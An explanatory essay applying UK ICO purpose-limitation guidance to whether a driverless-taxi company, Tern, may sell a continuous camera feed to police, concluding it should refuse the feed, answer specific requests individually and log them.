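Tern did not ask passers-by for consent when it filmed them, so it must have relied on another lawful basis. RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from the UK data regulator, lists six routes to reusing data collected on a basis other than consent, including one for fighting crime. ICO's *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?* explains that such reuse must be a targeted and proportionate way to achieve the purpose, with no reasonable, less intrusive alternative. Tern would also need a lawful basis for the new use.

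Tern can probably meet this test if the police ask for 20 minutes of video from two taxis that passed a robbery. Meeting it for the continuous feed would be harder, because 100 taxis working 17 hours a day would produce 1,700 hours of video a day from each camera position, nearly all of it showing people whom nobody suspects of anything.

Tern could instead try to show that the feed is compatible with the video's original purpose. It would have to consider the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the video, how sensitive the video is, the consequences for the people in it, and any safeguards. Pedestrians may expect a driverless taxi to film them so that it doesn't hit them, but not to record for the police that they visited a clinic or a mosque. The feed would very probably fail this test, and Tern has no practical way to ask every passer-by for consent.

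Another of the six routes covers reuse that is necessary for certain public-interest objectives and authorised by law. If the city wants a permanent camera network, its supporters should have to argue for it in a legislature, where the people on camera have some say, rather than obtain it through a sales contract, where they have none.

Tern should therefore turn down the sale and answer specific police requests one at a time. It should log each request, the reason for it and the amount of video it hands over. It should also compare each year's totals with the first year's, because an increase from two requests a month to 200 would mean that Tern was close to supplying the feed it refused to sell.
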